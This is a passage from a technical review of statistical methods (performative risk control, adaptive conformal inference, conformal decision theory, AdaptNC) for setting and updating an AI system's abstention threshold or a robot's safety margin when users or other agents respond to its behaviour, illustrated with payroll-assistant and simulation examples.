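An operator who collects labels at a new threshold has already put it into use. Performative risk control, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits the harm this can do. The operator starts at the most cautious setting and lowers the threshold λ in steps small enough to keep the risk within tolerance despite the shift each step might cause.

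### The procedure

The first threshold must have zero loss, which deferring every question achieves. Each round then has three steps:

1. Keep the current threshold λ in force and collect n labelled cases from the inputs it brings.
2. For every lower threshold λ′, add up the average loss that λ′ would have had on these cases, a confidence width c, and τ × (λ − λ′).
3. Move to the lowest λ′ whose total is at most α, or stay at λ if none qualifies.

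The confidence width allows for sampling error. The last term is a reserve for the change in inputs that the move will cause, and τ sets its size per unit of λ. The guarantees hold only if τ is at least ε, the sensitivity of the losses, which a randomized trial can estimate. The payroll trial's estimate was 0.06, so lowering λ by a whole point would need a reserve of 6 percentage points, more than the 5% tolerance. The operator would have to lower λ by fractions of a point, for instance by answering a random share of the questions that score 9.

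Before starting, the operator also chooses Δα, the amount by which the final loss may fall short of α. The procedure ends when a step is no longer than

Δλ = (Δα − 2c)/(2τ).

All earlier steps are longer than Δλ, so the number of rounds is at most the width of the range divided by Δλ, rounded up. But c also depends on the number of rounds, because the operator divides the accepted chance of failure, δ, equally among them. The operator must therefore find a maximum number of rounds and a minimum step that are consistent with each other before collecting any data. If no such pair exists, the method returns the zero-loss threshold.

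### What the procedure guarantees

If τ is at least ε and the loss varies continuously with λ, the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Each new threshold has a carried-over risk of at most α on the inputs that the previous threshold brought.
- Each threshold has a deployed risk of at most α once it is in force.
- The final threshold has a deployed risk of at least α − Δα, so it isn't much more cautious than the tolerance requires.

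The second guarantee matters most for safety, and its proof is short. Suppose the current threshold λ is safe. For a lower threshold λ′, let

A(λ′) = R(λ, λ′) + τ(λ − λ′).

This is the total from step 2 with the true carried-over risk in place of the sample average and its confidence width. It rises steadily as λ′ falls. Let λ° be the point where it reaches α. The sample has no influence on λ°, so the confidence width has to cover the sampling error only at this one point. When it does, the operator's own total at λ° is at least α, and the operator stops at λ° or above. The chosen λ′ therefore satisfies A(λ′) ≤ α. Putting λ′ into force changes the loss by at most ε(λ − λ′), so

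R(λ′) ≤ R(λ, λ′) + ε(λ − λ′) ≤ α − (τ − ε)(λ − λ′) ≤ α.

If A never reaches α within the range, every lower threshold is safe. The first threshold is safe because its loss is zero, and each later threshold is safe because the one before it was. Each round fails with probability at most δ divided by the permitted number of rounds, so the probability that any round fails is at most δ.

The third guarantee follows from the stopping rule. The last step is no longer than Δλ, so the unused reserve and the actual shift are each at most τΔλ. Sampling error adds at most 2c, and these bounds add up to Δα.

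This last guarantee concerns the loss, and a system can have a loss close to α while answering few questions. The assistant from the third section, whose deferrals drive away easy tasks, has a deployed error of exactly 5% both when it answers 56% of tasks and when it answers all of them, with a slightly higher error in between. A procedure that starts from full deferral and keeps the error at every deployed threshold within 5% will stop at 56% or just below, even though answering every task would also meet the limit.

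### The oscillating assistant again

The other example from the third section shows the benefit of the reserve. There, users sent harder tasks when the assistant answered more, and full recalibration produced deployed errors of over 40%. Take the deferral rate, 1 − u, as the setting, and ignore sampling error. Over the full range, the sensitivity is at most 1.2. With τ = 1.2 and a 5% tolerance, each round changes the answer rate from u to

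u′ = (0.05 + 1.2u)/(1.25 + 0.4u³).

The threshold starts at zero and rises to 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 in the first three rounds. It reaches 0.33 after ten rounds and 0.47 after twenty, approaching the stable point at 0.5 from below. The deployed error never exceeds 5%.

Most of the twenty-month delay comes from guarding against responses at answer rates the assistant never reaches. If the operator caps the answer rate at one half from the start, the sensitivity within the remaining range is only 0.15. With τ = 0.15, the answer rate goes to 0.25, 0.42 and 0.49 in three rounds, still without exceeding the tolerance. A narrower range also reduces the number of rounds the operator has to allow for, which reduces the confidence width.

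### The credit experiment

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated credit applications. A model predicts each applicant's risk of serious delinquency, meaning a badly overdue debt. The system approves an application automatically if the predicted risk is at most 1 − λ, and a person reviews the rest. The loss is 1 when the system approves someone who later becomes delinquent, and 0 otherwise. The procedure starts at λ = 1, where people review nearly every application.

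The data came from a public set of about 150,000 borrowers, of whom about 10,000 had become delinquent. The researchers balanced the two groups, because with so few delinquencies the average loss would have been close to zero at any threshold. They then simulated gaming by applicants. Any applicant who could get within the approval limit by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so, without becoming any less likely to fall behind on payments.

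A small change in λ alters the behavior only of applicants in a narrow band of predicted risk, so the sensitivity is at most 1.38, the share of delinquent applicants (0.432) times the highest density of their predicted risks (3.20). The other settings were n = 2,000 cases a round, α = 0.3, Δα = 0.082 and δ = 0.1, so a successful run had to end with a loss between 21.8% and 30%.

Almost every run succeeded at τ = 2. Smaller values gave longer steps and fewer rounds, and almost every run still succeeded at τ = 1, below the calculated sensitivity of 1.38. The final loss also remained under control at 0.8 and 0.5. The share of failed runs passed 10% only somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. The researchers suggest that the sensitivity along the path taken may lie in that interval, since 1.38 is a worst case over all thresholds. This is encouraging for an operator with a rough estimate of ε,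 but it comes from one kind of simulated response, and another could come much closer to the worst case.

#### The dependence on a normal approximation

The guarantee also depends on the method used to calculate c. Hoeffding's inequality is valid for any sample size and gives

c = √(ln(2T/δ)/(2n)),

where T is the permitted number of rounds. Since λ ranges from 0 to 1, the minimum step has to be at least 1/T, which requires

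T × (Δα − 2c) ≥ 2τ.

At the experiment's settings, the left side is largest at T = 15, where c = 0.0378 and the product is about 0.097. With τ = 1.38, the right side is 2.76, so the procedure would have returned λ = 1 without taking a step. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the procedure would need about 3,150 cases a round and a limit of several hundred rounds to start at this τ.

The researchers instead used the central limit theorem to approximate the sample average as normally distributed. A loss that averages at most 30% has a variance of at most 0.21, which makes c small enough for a solution to exist with a limit of a few hundred rounds. The approximation is probably good with 2,000 cases and a loss near 30%, but it is less reliable in the extreme tails, which matter here because δ is divided among so many rounds. It would be worse for a payroll assistant with a 5% tolerance and a few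 hundred cases. Because the method relies on this approximation, the guarantee of a probability of at least 1 − δ is also approximate.

#### Controlling the worst losses

The average loss can look acceptable even when a few cases go very badly. Li and colleagues extend the method to measures such as the average of the worst 10% of losses, known as conditional value at risk. The procedure stays the same, but τ must be ten times as large for this measure, because the whole shift in the average might fall on the worst tenth of cases.

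In this version's experiment, each delinquency caused a random loss between 0 and 1, and the researchers kept the natural delinquency rate of 6.4%. The sensitivity dropped to 0.205, so τ had to be at least 2.05. With 10,000 cases a round, a tolerance of 0.25 and a slack of 0.12, the final tail loss stayed within the bounds.

This is a weaker test of tail control than it appears. At most 6.4% of applicants could cause any loss, so the worst 10% always included every loss, and the tail average was ten times the ordinary average. A setting with many small losses and a few large ones would be more informative.

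### Choosing τ

If τ is too small, the deployed risk can exceed α, but the proof also bounds it. The reserve for a step can't exceed α, so no step is longer than α/τ, and the deployed risk is at most α × ε/τ. In the payroll trial, the estimated sensitivity was 0.06 but could plausibly have been as high as 0.11. If the operator sets τ = 0.06 and the true sensitivity is 0.11, the deployed risk could reach 9.2% instead of 5%.

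The procedure doesn't correct such a mistake, because it can lower λ or keep it but never raise it. If new data show that the risk at the current threshold exceeds the tolerance, no lower threshold qualifies, so the procedure stops and returns the threshold that just failed. An operator should add a rule that goes back to the previous threshold when this happens. The same rule helps when inputs become harder for outside reasons, such as a new office abroad. The guarantees don't cover such changes, because they assume that each threshold always leads to the same distribution of inputs.

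A large τ requires more time and labels. Suppose the payroll operator wants to be able to lower λ from 10, which defers everything, to 7, with a final loss between 1% and 5% and δ = 0.05. Under the normal approximation, τ = 0.06 would require about 2,800 labelled questions in each of up to 25 rounds, or 70,000 altogether. τ = 0.11 would require about 3,150 in each of up to 45 rounds, or 142,000. The run would probably end early, since the trial found a deployed loss of 7.2% at λ = 8.

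The operator may be able to justify a smaller τ, because the safety proof only needs a limit on how much harder the inputs can get as λ falls. In the payroll trial, the questions got easier when the threshold dropped from 8 to 7, so over that range the reserve of 6 points per unit guards against a shift that didn't happen. If a trial covering the whole range consistently showed easier inputs at lower thresholds, it would support a much smaller reserve. Only the third guarantee, which prevents excessive caution, also needs a limit on how much easier the inputs can get.

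### Safety radii for moving agents

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a close counterpart in robotics, where a car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a radius r around it. A larger radius is more cautious, like a higher λ. Binny and Dixit's method, described in the third section, recalibrates such a margin until it settles, and its guarantee applies only then. The newer method adds a reserve for the pedestrian's reaction, so its guarantee also covers the rounds before the margin settles.

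In each round, called an episode, the car follows its current plan many times. The operator records the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions in each run, and takes a high quantile q of these distances. The next radius must satisfy

r_new ≥ q + β × (change in the car's plan).

Here the size of a change in the plan is the largest change in the car's control input at any moment, and β is a limit on how far it can move the pedestrian from the path they would otherwise have taken. Researchers can derive β from limits on how strongly the car responds to its controls, how strongly the pedestrian responds to the car, and how fast a small difference in either one's position or speed can grow.

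The new plan depends on the new radius, so the operator has to find both together. One way is to search over radii and compute the plan for each. A cheaper way uses a second constant that limits how much the plan changes when the radius changes by 1. Its product with β, called κ, limits how far the required radius can move in response to a change in the deployed one. It is therefore an upper bound on the size of the loop gain. The requirement becomes r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r|, and if κ is below 1, its smallest solution is

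- (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r, so the radius can shrink;
- (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is larger than r, so the radius has to grow.

The first formula is the partial step from the third section, with g = 1/(1 + κ). The second formula goes further than the data alone would suggest, because the pedestrian may also react to the more cautious plan.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded runs, the pedestrian stays within the new radius in at least a fraction 1 − α of future runs. If the planner can find a route that respects this radius, the car is safe at least as often. The δ applies to each episode separately, so with δ = 0.05 and 20 episodes, the failure probabilities add up to 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about the whole sequence. Performative risk control avoids this by dividing δ among the rounds.

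#### When the radius settles

The paper proves convergence if κ is below 1/3. If the current radius is a distance e from the stable one, q can differ from the stable radius by up to κe, even with perfect measurement. When the radius has to grow, the formula adds another κe and divides by 1 − κ, so the new distance can be as large as 2κe/(1 − κ). This is smaller than e only if κ is below 1/3. When the radius shrinks, the divisor is 1 + κ, so any κ below 1 reduces the distance. A procedure that starts with a generous radius mostly shrinks it, which may explain why it can converge in practice with a larger κ.

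Measurement errors also add up. If each measurement of q is within C of the true value, the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of its stable value. At κ = 0.3, the final error can be ten times the measurement error, so narrowly meeting the convergence condition does not ensure a small final error.

#### Results with a pedestrian and with drones

In the first simulation, a car drives past a pedestrian who moves away from it, a reaction the prediction deliberately ignores. Each episode had 1,000 runs, and the target was for the pedestrian to stay within the radius in 90% of them. The radius shrank to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target. Setting the radius to q without a reserve made coverage fall almost to zero in the early episodes, though it recovered once the radius stabilized. Methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54 and also had coverage near zero.

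The second simulation involved one drone flying among five others, with 200 runs per episode. The radius went from 8 meters to 3.82 after one update and to about 1 meter after five. With q = 1.31 and κ = 0.6, the formula gives (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 for the first update. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the drone made better progress toward its goal as the radius shrank. The radius stabilized even though κ was well above the proven limit of 1/3.

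However, no method caused unsafe runs in this second simulation, not even the one without a reserve. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to changes in the first drone's plan. The result shows that the reserve need not make an agent permanently overcautious, but only the pedestrian simulation shows that leaving it out can be unsafe.

### The 2026 extensions

Two later papers apply the same update to other kinds of controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that react continuously to the system's state, using an imperfect model of how the system moves. Here the margin covers the model's error. Changing the margin changes where the system goes, and therefore how wrong the model is.

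An example in the paper shows that a margin calibrated on safe data can make a system unsafe. A controller has to keep a position x from falling below zero. Its model predicts that a positive input moves x up, but it actually moves x down. The calibration runs use a constant negative input, so x rises and every run is safe. The model's error on these runs is large, so the margin is large too. To satisfy that margin, the new controller applies a strong positive input, which its model predicts will keep x further from zero. The input instead pushes x down, and under the conditions in the paper, every run falls below zero.

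When β is unknown, the paper also suggests estimating an upper limit for it from data, since the theoretical value grows exponentially with the length of a run and can be too large to be useful for long tasks. If the estimated limit has probability δ_β of being too low, the overall confidence falls from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β. Using a τ estimated from a trial likewise lowers the confidence by that estimate's probability of failure, provided the estimate is a valid upper limit for every pair of thresholds in the range, not just the pair the trial compared.

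In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and κ = 0.3, the margin settled after about two episodes. The model error stayed within the margin in 99.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% for recalibration without a reserve and 66.8% for a single calibration. The target was 90%, so the reserve was larger than necessary for this maze. All three methods avoided every obstacle. A single calibration was adequate in another test, which involved balancing a pendulum.

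*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the approach to teams of robots, with a separate margin and sensitivity limit for each class of robot. Because robots on the same mission influence one another, the method counts each mission as one case. An operator whose questions come in clusters from the same teams has a similar problem. If no new set of margins satisfies all the requirements, the method returns to the initial margins, which must be known to be safe.

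In their first case study, Cherenson and Panagou simulated three light and three heavy drones carrying a load together. They derived sensitivity limits of 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones, then checked these limits by running the same mission under two sets of margins with identical random disturbances. Every measured change was below its limit. After five rounds of 500 missions, the errors stayed within the margins in 99.93% of missions for the light drones and 96.11% for the heavy ones, against a target of 90%. The light drones' margin fell from 1.5 to 0.159 newtons, but the heavy drones' margin fell only to 1.481.

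Paired runs of this kind would also be the best way to measure sensitivity for an abstention threshold. They are possible for an agent in a simulator, which can restart from the same state with the same random numbers. An employee can't repeat the same month under a different threshold, so the operator has to compare randomly assigned groups of users.

### How the two approaches differ

Both approaches need a safe starting point and a limit on the response. For moving agents, physics can supply part of the limit, since a pedestrian can only walk so fast and a drone's motors have a maximum force. Nothing comparable limits how many hard questions employees will send next month, so the operator of an abstention threshold has to rely on a trial, or on the fact that a loss between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1.

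Labelling also takes less work with the robot, because its sensors record where the pedestrian went, whereas somebody has to check each of the assistant's drafts, including those it withheld. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also need fewer runs per round, since they only estimate a quantile and accept a 10% miss rate. Their formula requires at least 150 runs at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and at 200 runs it selects the third-largest error (the 198th-smallest) as q. Cherenson and Panagou use exact binomial probabilities, which need only 29 missions for the same α and δ. With 200 runs, their rule would select roughly the 188th-smallest error, which allows a noticeably smaller margin with the same guarantee.

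Underestimating the response also has different consequences in the two methods. In performative risk control, the reserve is in the same units as the loss, so the excess loss grows in proportion to the error in τ. If τ is 10% too low, the deployed risk can exceed α by at most about a ninth. A safety radius is a distance, and coverage can fall sharply when the radius is only slightly too small. If nearly all pedestrians deviate by between 0.75 and 0.78 meters, a radius of 0.78 covers them and one of 0.74 covers almost none. However, the radius can grow again in the next episode if the new runs show larger errors, while performative risk control has no such step.

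### If users respond abruptly

The main objection to performative risk control is that it assumes a gradual response. If most employees stop asking tax questions as soon as λ passes a certain value, a tiny change in λ causes a large change in the inputs, and no finite τ is enough. Li and colleagues say their theory extends to losses that jump when λ changes, and they smooth such a jump in the credit experiment, but this concerns only the loss on a fixed case. They still assume that similar thresholds bring similar losses. Their simulated applicants satisfy this assumption because they have many different risk scores and so change their behavior at different thresholds.

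An operator who knows the size of a jump can add that amount to the reserve for any step that might cross the jump. This works only if the jump is smaller than the tolerance. In the payroll example, the change between λ = 7 and λ = 8 was 6 points when scored at λ = 7. If that entire change happened at one setting and in the harmful direction, a 5% tolerance couldn't cover it.

It is safer to change how many people face the new threshold. Suppose the operator randomly selects teams that together send a share w of the questions, gives them a lower threshold, and has the assistant defer every question from the other teams. If the teams don't influence one another and keep sending the same number of questions, the average loss is w times the loss at the lower threshold. The selected teams' loss can't exceed 1, however abruptly they respond, so exposing 5% of the volume keeps the average within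 5%. The operator then measures the loss in those teams and raises w accordingly. Even when the average is low, though, the exposed teams could have a very high error rate until the first results arrive. The average can also exceed 5% if the teams start sending far more questions, unless the operator caps the number that the assistant may answer under the lower threshold.

### If the procedure never leaves full deferral

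Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may return only the zero-loss threshold. This is likely when the tolerance is small compared with the confidence width. With 199 payroll cases, Hoeffding's width alone exceeds the 5% tolerance, so no threshold can pass even if the operator plans a single round. More labels narrow the width but don't reduce a large τ, which makes every step short and increases the number of rounds.

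Full deferral may also be a poor way to collect data. Employees who never get an answer have little reason to keep asking, so few questions may arrive, and those that do may come from people who haven't yet noticed that the system never answers. The operator could wait months for 2,000 cases. An agent that hands over every step also never sees the states its own actions would lead to.

The safety proof requires only that the first deployed risk be at most α, so the procedure doesn't have to start at zero loss. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make the same assumption about their first radius. An operator whose assistant has run at λ = 9 for a year, with a measured loss safely below the tolerance, can begin there. The uncertainty in that measurement adds to δ, but users already find the assistant worth asking, and the procedure needs fewer rounds because the remaining range is shorter.

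## Adjusting the threshold continuously from observed errors

Performative risk control needs a limit on how strongly users respond, and it can lower the threshold λ but never raise it. Adaptive conformal inference needs no such limit, but it controls only the average loss over many questions. It raises λ slightly after each wrong answer and lowers it otherwise.

### The update and its bound

Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for prediction sets. For an abstention threshold, the update after question t is

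λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α),

where ℓ_t is the loss on that question and η is the step size. A wrong answer raises λ by η(1 − α), and a right answer or a deferral lowers it by ηα. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an error raises λ by 0.095 and any other question lowers it by 0.005, so 19 questions without an error cancel one error. At a setting between whole numbers, such as λ = 7.3, the payroll assistant answers 70% of the questions that score 7.

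Adding up T updates gives λ_{T+1} − λ_1 = η × (total loss − αT), so

average loss = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ_1)/(ηT).

It remains to limit λ_{T+1}. Let λmax be a setting at and above which the system always defers. Deferral has zero loss, so from there λ can only fall. It can pass λmax only in a single step from below, so it never exceeds λmax + η. Therefore

average loss ≤ α + (λmax − λ_1 + η)/(ηT).

For the payroll assistant, λmax is 10. Starting from λ = 7 with η = 0.1, the extra term is 31/T. The assistant can therefore give at most 31 wrong answers beyond 5% of the questions, so its loss can be as high as 8.1% over 1,000 questions and 5.3% over 10,000. If it starts from full deferral instead, it can give at most 1 extra wrong answer.

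The proof only adds up losses that occurred. It doesn't use exchangeability or a response map, so the bound still holds if employees send harder questions, game the score, or react months later. It would hold even if an adversary who knew λ chose every question. However, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual conformal one, because it covers only the average over the stream.

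Gibbs and Candès adjust the miss rate used to build each prediction set, starting at 10% with a step size of 0.005. After T rounds, the gap between the actual and target miss rates is then at most 181/T. This bound holds whether the actual rate is above or below the target, because an empty set always misses and an infinite set never does. Over 70 rounds the bound would be about 2.6, which rules nothing out because two miss rates can't differ by more than 1. The method's loss of coverage in the active-learning comparison described earlier therefore doesn't contradict the bound.

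They tested the method on daily stock volatility with a 90% target, measuring coverage over 500-day windows. Coverage stayed close to the target on all 12 stocks, varying no more than independent coin flips would. With a fixed level, coverage strayed far from the target on four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. These shifts came from the market rather than from the predictions.

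### Conditions that an operator can break

The operator has to learn whether each answer was wrong. Deferred drafts have zero loss and don't need to be checked, so the method requires less checking than calibration. But an unreported error counts as a success. If employees report only half of the errors, the update holds reported errors to 5%, and the true loss can reach 10%. An operator who can't check every answer can select a random fifth of incoming questions in advance, check those and update only on them. The bound then applies to the checked questions and takes five times as long to become equally tight.

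The operator also needs to let the stored λ rise above λmax. If the system makes an error when λ is just below λmax, the update pushes λ past λmax, and the system defers until enough questions have passed to offset the error. With a cap, λ could fall slightly below λmax after one deferral, the system could answer the next question wrongly, and λ would return to the cap. In the worst case, the system would answer every second question wrongly.

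*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses adaptive conformal inference in a safety filter for robots and limits the uncertainty set to a radius calibrated in advance. The limit keeps the filter's search manageable, but the distribution-free argument is no longer enough by itself, because even the largest permitted set can fail to contain the true value.

A floor on λ at the permissive end prevents a long delay when the error rate rises. Suppose the assistant answers every question and gets only 3% wrong. Without a floor, λ keeps falling, from 0 to about −20 over 10,000 questions at η = 0.1. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, λ takes about 1,300 questions to climb back to 0, and the assistant gives about 270 wrong answers before it defers at all. The average error rate over the whole period is still 5%. A floor at λ = 0 prevents this delay and keeps the bound intact, because it can only raise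 λ above the value the update would give.

### What the average leaves open

A system can satisfy the bound without giving any right answers. If every answer is wrong, each error raises λ by as much as 19 deferrals lower it, so the system answers one question in 20 and its loss is 5%, exactly the target. The update lowers λ whenever the loss is below α, which prevents the system from getting stuck at full deferral but also makes it keep answering even when its answers are always wrong.

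Errors can also cluster in time. The proof works from any starting question, with the current λ in place of λ_1. With a floor at 0 and η = 0.1, any stretch of questions can contain up to 101 errors beyond the 5%. In a week of 500 questions, this allows up to 126 wrong answers, or 25%. Raising the floor to 6 reduces the maximum to 66, or 13%.

The bound applies to the average error across all tasks, so the error on any one kind can exceed it. If the cross-border share rises, the update restores the average partly by deferring more of the routine questions. The operator could keep a separate λ for each kind, and each would have its own bound. But if 100 of 1,000 questions are cross-border, the extra term in their bound would be 31 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a single bound on all 1,000.

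### A monthly version of the feedback loop

The two-task assistant from the third section, which receives harder tasks when it answers more, shows how the update behaves when users respond. Each month, the operator changes the answer rate u by

−η × (deployed error − 0.05).

The deployed error is 0.05u + 0.4u⁴. At the stable point, u = 0.5, the error rises by 0.25 per unit of u, so a small deviation from that point changes by a factor of 1 − 0.25η each month. The loop settles if η is below 8 and oscillates above that.

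| Month | Answer rate, η = 4 | Deployed error | Answer rate, η = 10 | Deployed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 2.4% | 0.357 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.460 | 4.1% | 0.614 | 8.7% |
| 2 | 0.496 | 4.9% | 0.240 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 5.0% | 0.607 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 5.0% | 0.261 | 1.5% |

With η = 10, the answer rate ends up alternating between about 0.61 and 0.25, with error rates of 8.6% and 1.4%. These average exactly 5%, so an auditor who looked only at the long-run average would see nothing wrong. A monthly update also gives every month equal weight, so if the months with the higher answer rate brought three times as many tasks, the average error per task would be 6.8%. Updating after each task avoids this weighting problem.

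#### Why this differs from refitting

Refitting on last month's inputs sets the carried-over risk to 5%, while the update responds to the deployed risk. Both methods leave the threshold unchanged only when the deployed risk is 5%, so they have the same stable points. They differ in how far they move the threshold when the deployed risk is not 5%.

Refitting accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.25 slope, the part that comes from answering more of the same tasks. Near the stable point, it therefore moves u by 1/0.10 = 10 times the gap between the deployed error and the target. This is equivalent to using η = 10, which is above the limit of 8. With realized errors, the operator can choose η for the full slope, which they can estimate by observing how the deployed error changes with u.

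Further from the stable point, refitting also extrapolates, and it once raised the answer rate from 0.241 to 0.899 in one month. The update can raise the answer rate by at most 0.05η a month, or 0.2 at η = 4, because the error can't be more than 5 points below target. Refitting keeps no record of earlier excess errors, so the error rate over its cycle averages nearly 22%. Under the update, months with error above the target push u down until months with error below the target have offset them.

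Adjusting the threshold from realized errors doesn't help when more caution raises the deployed risk. In the earlier example where deferrals drive away easy tasks, the deployed error is on target at u = 1 but rises by 0.04 for each unit by which u falls. A deviation therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 0.04η, which exceeds 1 for any positive step size η. The answer rate still slides toward 0.556, but slowly. Starting from 0.95 with η = 4, it falls by 0.7 percentage points in the first month and never by more than 1.8 in a month.

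### Choosing the step size

A larger η tightens the bound but makes λ less steady. For the payroll assistant, rough figures follow if users don't respond and the loss falls by 1.7 points per unit of λ, as it does between 7 and 8 on a fixed set of questions:

| η | Rise in λ after an error | Extra errors allowed, starting at λ = 7 | Typical fluctuation in λ | Questions needed to close 63% of a gap |
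|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 301 | 0.12 | 5,900 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 31 | 0.37 | 590 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 4 | 1.2 | 59 |

The bound looks best at η = 1, but one error then makes the assistant defer on nearly a whole extra score level. Employees would notice such swings and might change what they send.

Gibbs and Candès chose a step size η of 0.005 because it kept their setting fairly stable while still letting it follow shifts in the data. Their theory supports a step size proportional to the square root of how far the ideal setting moves in each round, so faster shifts call for larger steps. But if the inputs change quickly because λ does, a larger η makes them change even more. An operator who sees rapid shifts should therefore check whether λ is causing them before increasing η.

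*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) lists several refinements, including combining several step sizes and shrinking the step over time. The usual way to combine step sizes is to give more weight to those that would have done better on recent data. But in a feedback loop, that data depends on the threshold that was in force. The comparison therefore measures the alternatives' carried-over risk, which can differ from the loss they would have caused if deployed.

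Shrinking the step size η eventually brings it below the stability limit, provided that more caution lowers the deployed risk. If η shrinks like 1/√t and λ has a floor, the average loss still approaches α or less, but the extra term falls like 1/√T instead of 1/T. The system also reacts more slowly to outside changes.

### Late error reports

An employee may discover a wrong tax answer only when the next payslip arrives. If every outcome becomes known d questions late, reports of earlier errors can keep raising λ after the system has started to defer. Repeating the proof with this delay shows that it adds at most d wrong answers to the total. With a delay of 200 questions, the payroll assistant's 31 extra errors become 231, so its loss over 10,000 questions can be as high as 7.3%. The long-run average is still at most 5%.

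Delay has a more serious effect on stability. In the monthly loop, one extra month before errors are known lowers the limit on η from 8 to 4, and two extra months lower it to about 2.5. With one month's delay, η = 4 no longer settles in three months and instead produces swings near the stable point that repeat about every six months and don't die out. An operator should therefore measure the reporting delay before choosing η, and reduce η if reports begin to arrive later.

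A slow response from users has the opposite effect here. If reports are prompt and users move only 20% of the remaining way to their new habits each month, the limit rises from 8 to about 17.

Robots can face reporting delays too. In *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) make safety claims about several future steps at once, so they learn only later whether each claim held. They stagger the updates to allow for this delay and obtain a long-run safety guarantee.

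### Conformal decision theory

The bound so far assumes that the most cautious setting has zero loss and takes effect immediately. Either assumption can fail for an agent that acts in steps. A robot moving toward a person can't stop instantly, and the payroll team that takes over deferred questions also makes mistakes. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) relaxes both assumptions. It applies the same update directly to a system's decisions and allows any loss between 0 and 1.

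They require a safe setting, λsafe, and a number of steps, K. Whenever the system has been at least as cautious as λsafe for K steps in a row, its average loss over those steps must be at most α, whatever the inputs. With λ again defined so that higher means more cautious, the bound becomes

average loss ≤ α + ((λsafe − λ_1)/η + K)/T.

With K = 1 and λsafe = λmax, this bound reduces to the earlier one. An agent that needs 20 steps to get out of trouble has K = 20, which adds at most 19 to the total loss. K measures how long caution takes to work, not a delay in learning about errors. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) uses the same bound for robots that each plan around their predictions of the others.

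The requirement has to hold for every possible sequence of inputs. For the payroll assistant, this would mean that the payroll team never gets more than 5% of any K consecutive questions wrong, even if the questions become much harder.

In one simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot picks items from a conveyor belt and controls the belt's speed, λ, between 0 and 1. The speed it chooses determines the data it receives. It attempts 10√λ items per step on average and fails on each with probability 0.2λ, so a 5% failure rate corresponds to a speed of 0.25. The robot is not given any of these figures. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, its average failure rate never exceeded 5%, and it did as well as a controller that was given the right speed. Two standard learning algorithms, one designed to maximize successful grasps and the other to minimize failures, both exceeded the 5% limit.

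This test favors the method because the belt responds immediately and a lower speed always means fewer failures. Users of an AI system can respond late, and more caution can bring the system harder tasks.

A second simulation shows the danger of a small step. A robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from a video, so they couldn't react to it. With a step size of η = 50 the robot collided, while with 100, 500 and 1,000 it crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds. When it instead used adaptive conformal inference on predictions of the pedestrians' paths, it took 25 to 27 seconds and still had collisions. The results come from a single scene, but they suggest that a step small enough to prevent oscillation may adapt too slowly to prevent an immediate accident. Such a system needs a separate safeguard for urgent risks.

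Lekeufack and colleagues do not guarantee that the method will be useful. In their simulated stock trading, the method kept losses within the limit even with a misleading forecast, but it earned good returns only when the forecast was informative.

### Updating the score as well as the threshold

Sometimes no threshold works well because the confidence score has become outdated. *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) addresses this problem for regions that predict where a robot or another moving object will be. The threshold sets the size of a region and the score sets its shape. AdaptNC adjusts the threshold at every step and refits the score every 20 or 100 steps, giving more weight to recent data when conditions seem to be changing quickly.

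Changing the score creates a feedback problem within the system, because a threshold tuned to the old score may be far too high or too low for the new one. AdaptNC replays recent observations under the new score and reruns the threshold updates on them before making its next prediction. An abstention system that replaces its score needs a similar step. But replaying old questions shows only how the new score ranks them, not how users will respond to the new pattern of answers and deferrals.

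Tumu and colleagues compared AdaptNC with DtACI, a version of adaptive conformal inference that combines several step sizes, and with a fixed threshold. They ran three simulations with a 90% coverage target, using 50 random seeds and 6,000 steps each:

| Coverage | Indoor localization | Social navigation | Drone with wearing motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptNC | 90.6% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| AdaptNC without replay | 94.8% | 87.9% | 80.1% |
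| DtACI | 92.2% | 80.0% | 87.4% |
| Fixed threshold | 97.1% | 3.0% | 60.1% |

AdaptNC's regions were also smaller than DtACI's in all three simulations, by a factor of 11 for the drone. Without replay, coverage swung up and down, and the regions were larger than with replay.

The social-navigation test comes closest to a case where users respond to the system. Eight agents share a space, and each reacts to others within a radius that gradually grows. The agents' behavior changes a great deal, which explains why the fixed threshold collapses. But the researchers programmed this growth in advance, independently of the predictions, so the test doesn't show whether AdaptNC would settle if its own regions changed the agents' behavior.

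Cherenson and Panagou point out that AdaptNC's coverage guarantee also applies only to the long-run average. Its proof requires the disturbance from refitting and replay to fade on average. A loop that keeps oscillating could violate this condition, because each swing would require another substantial change to the score.

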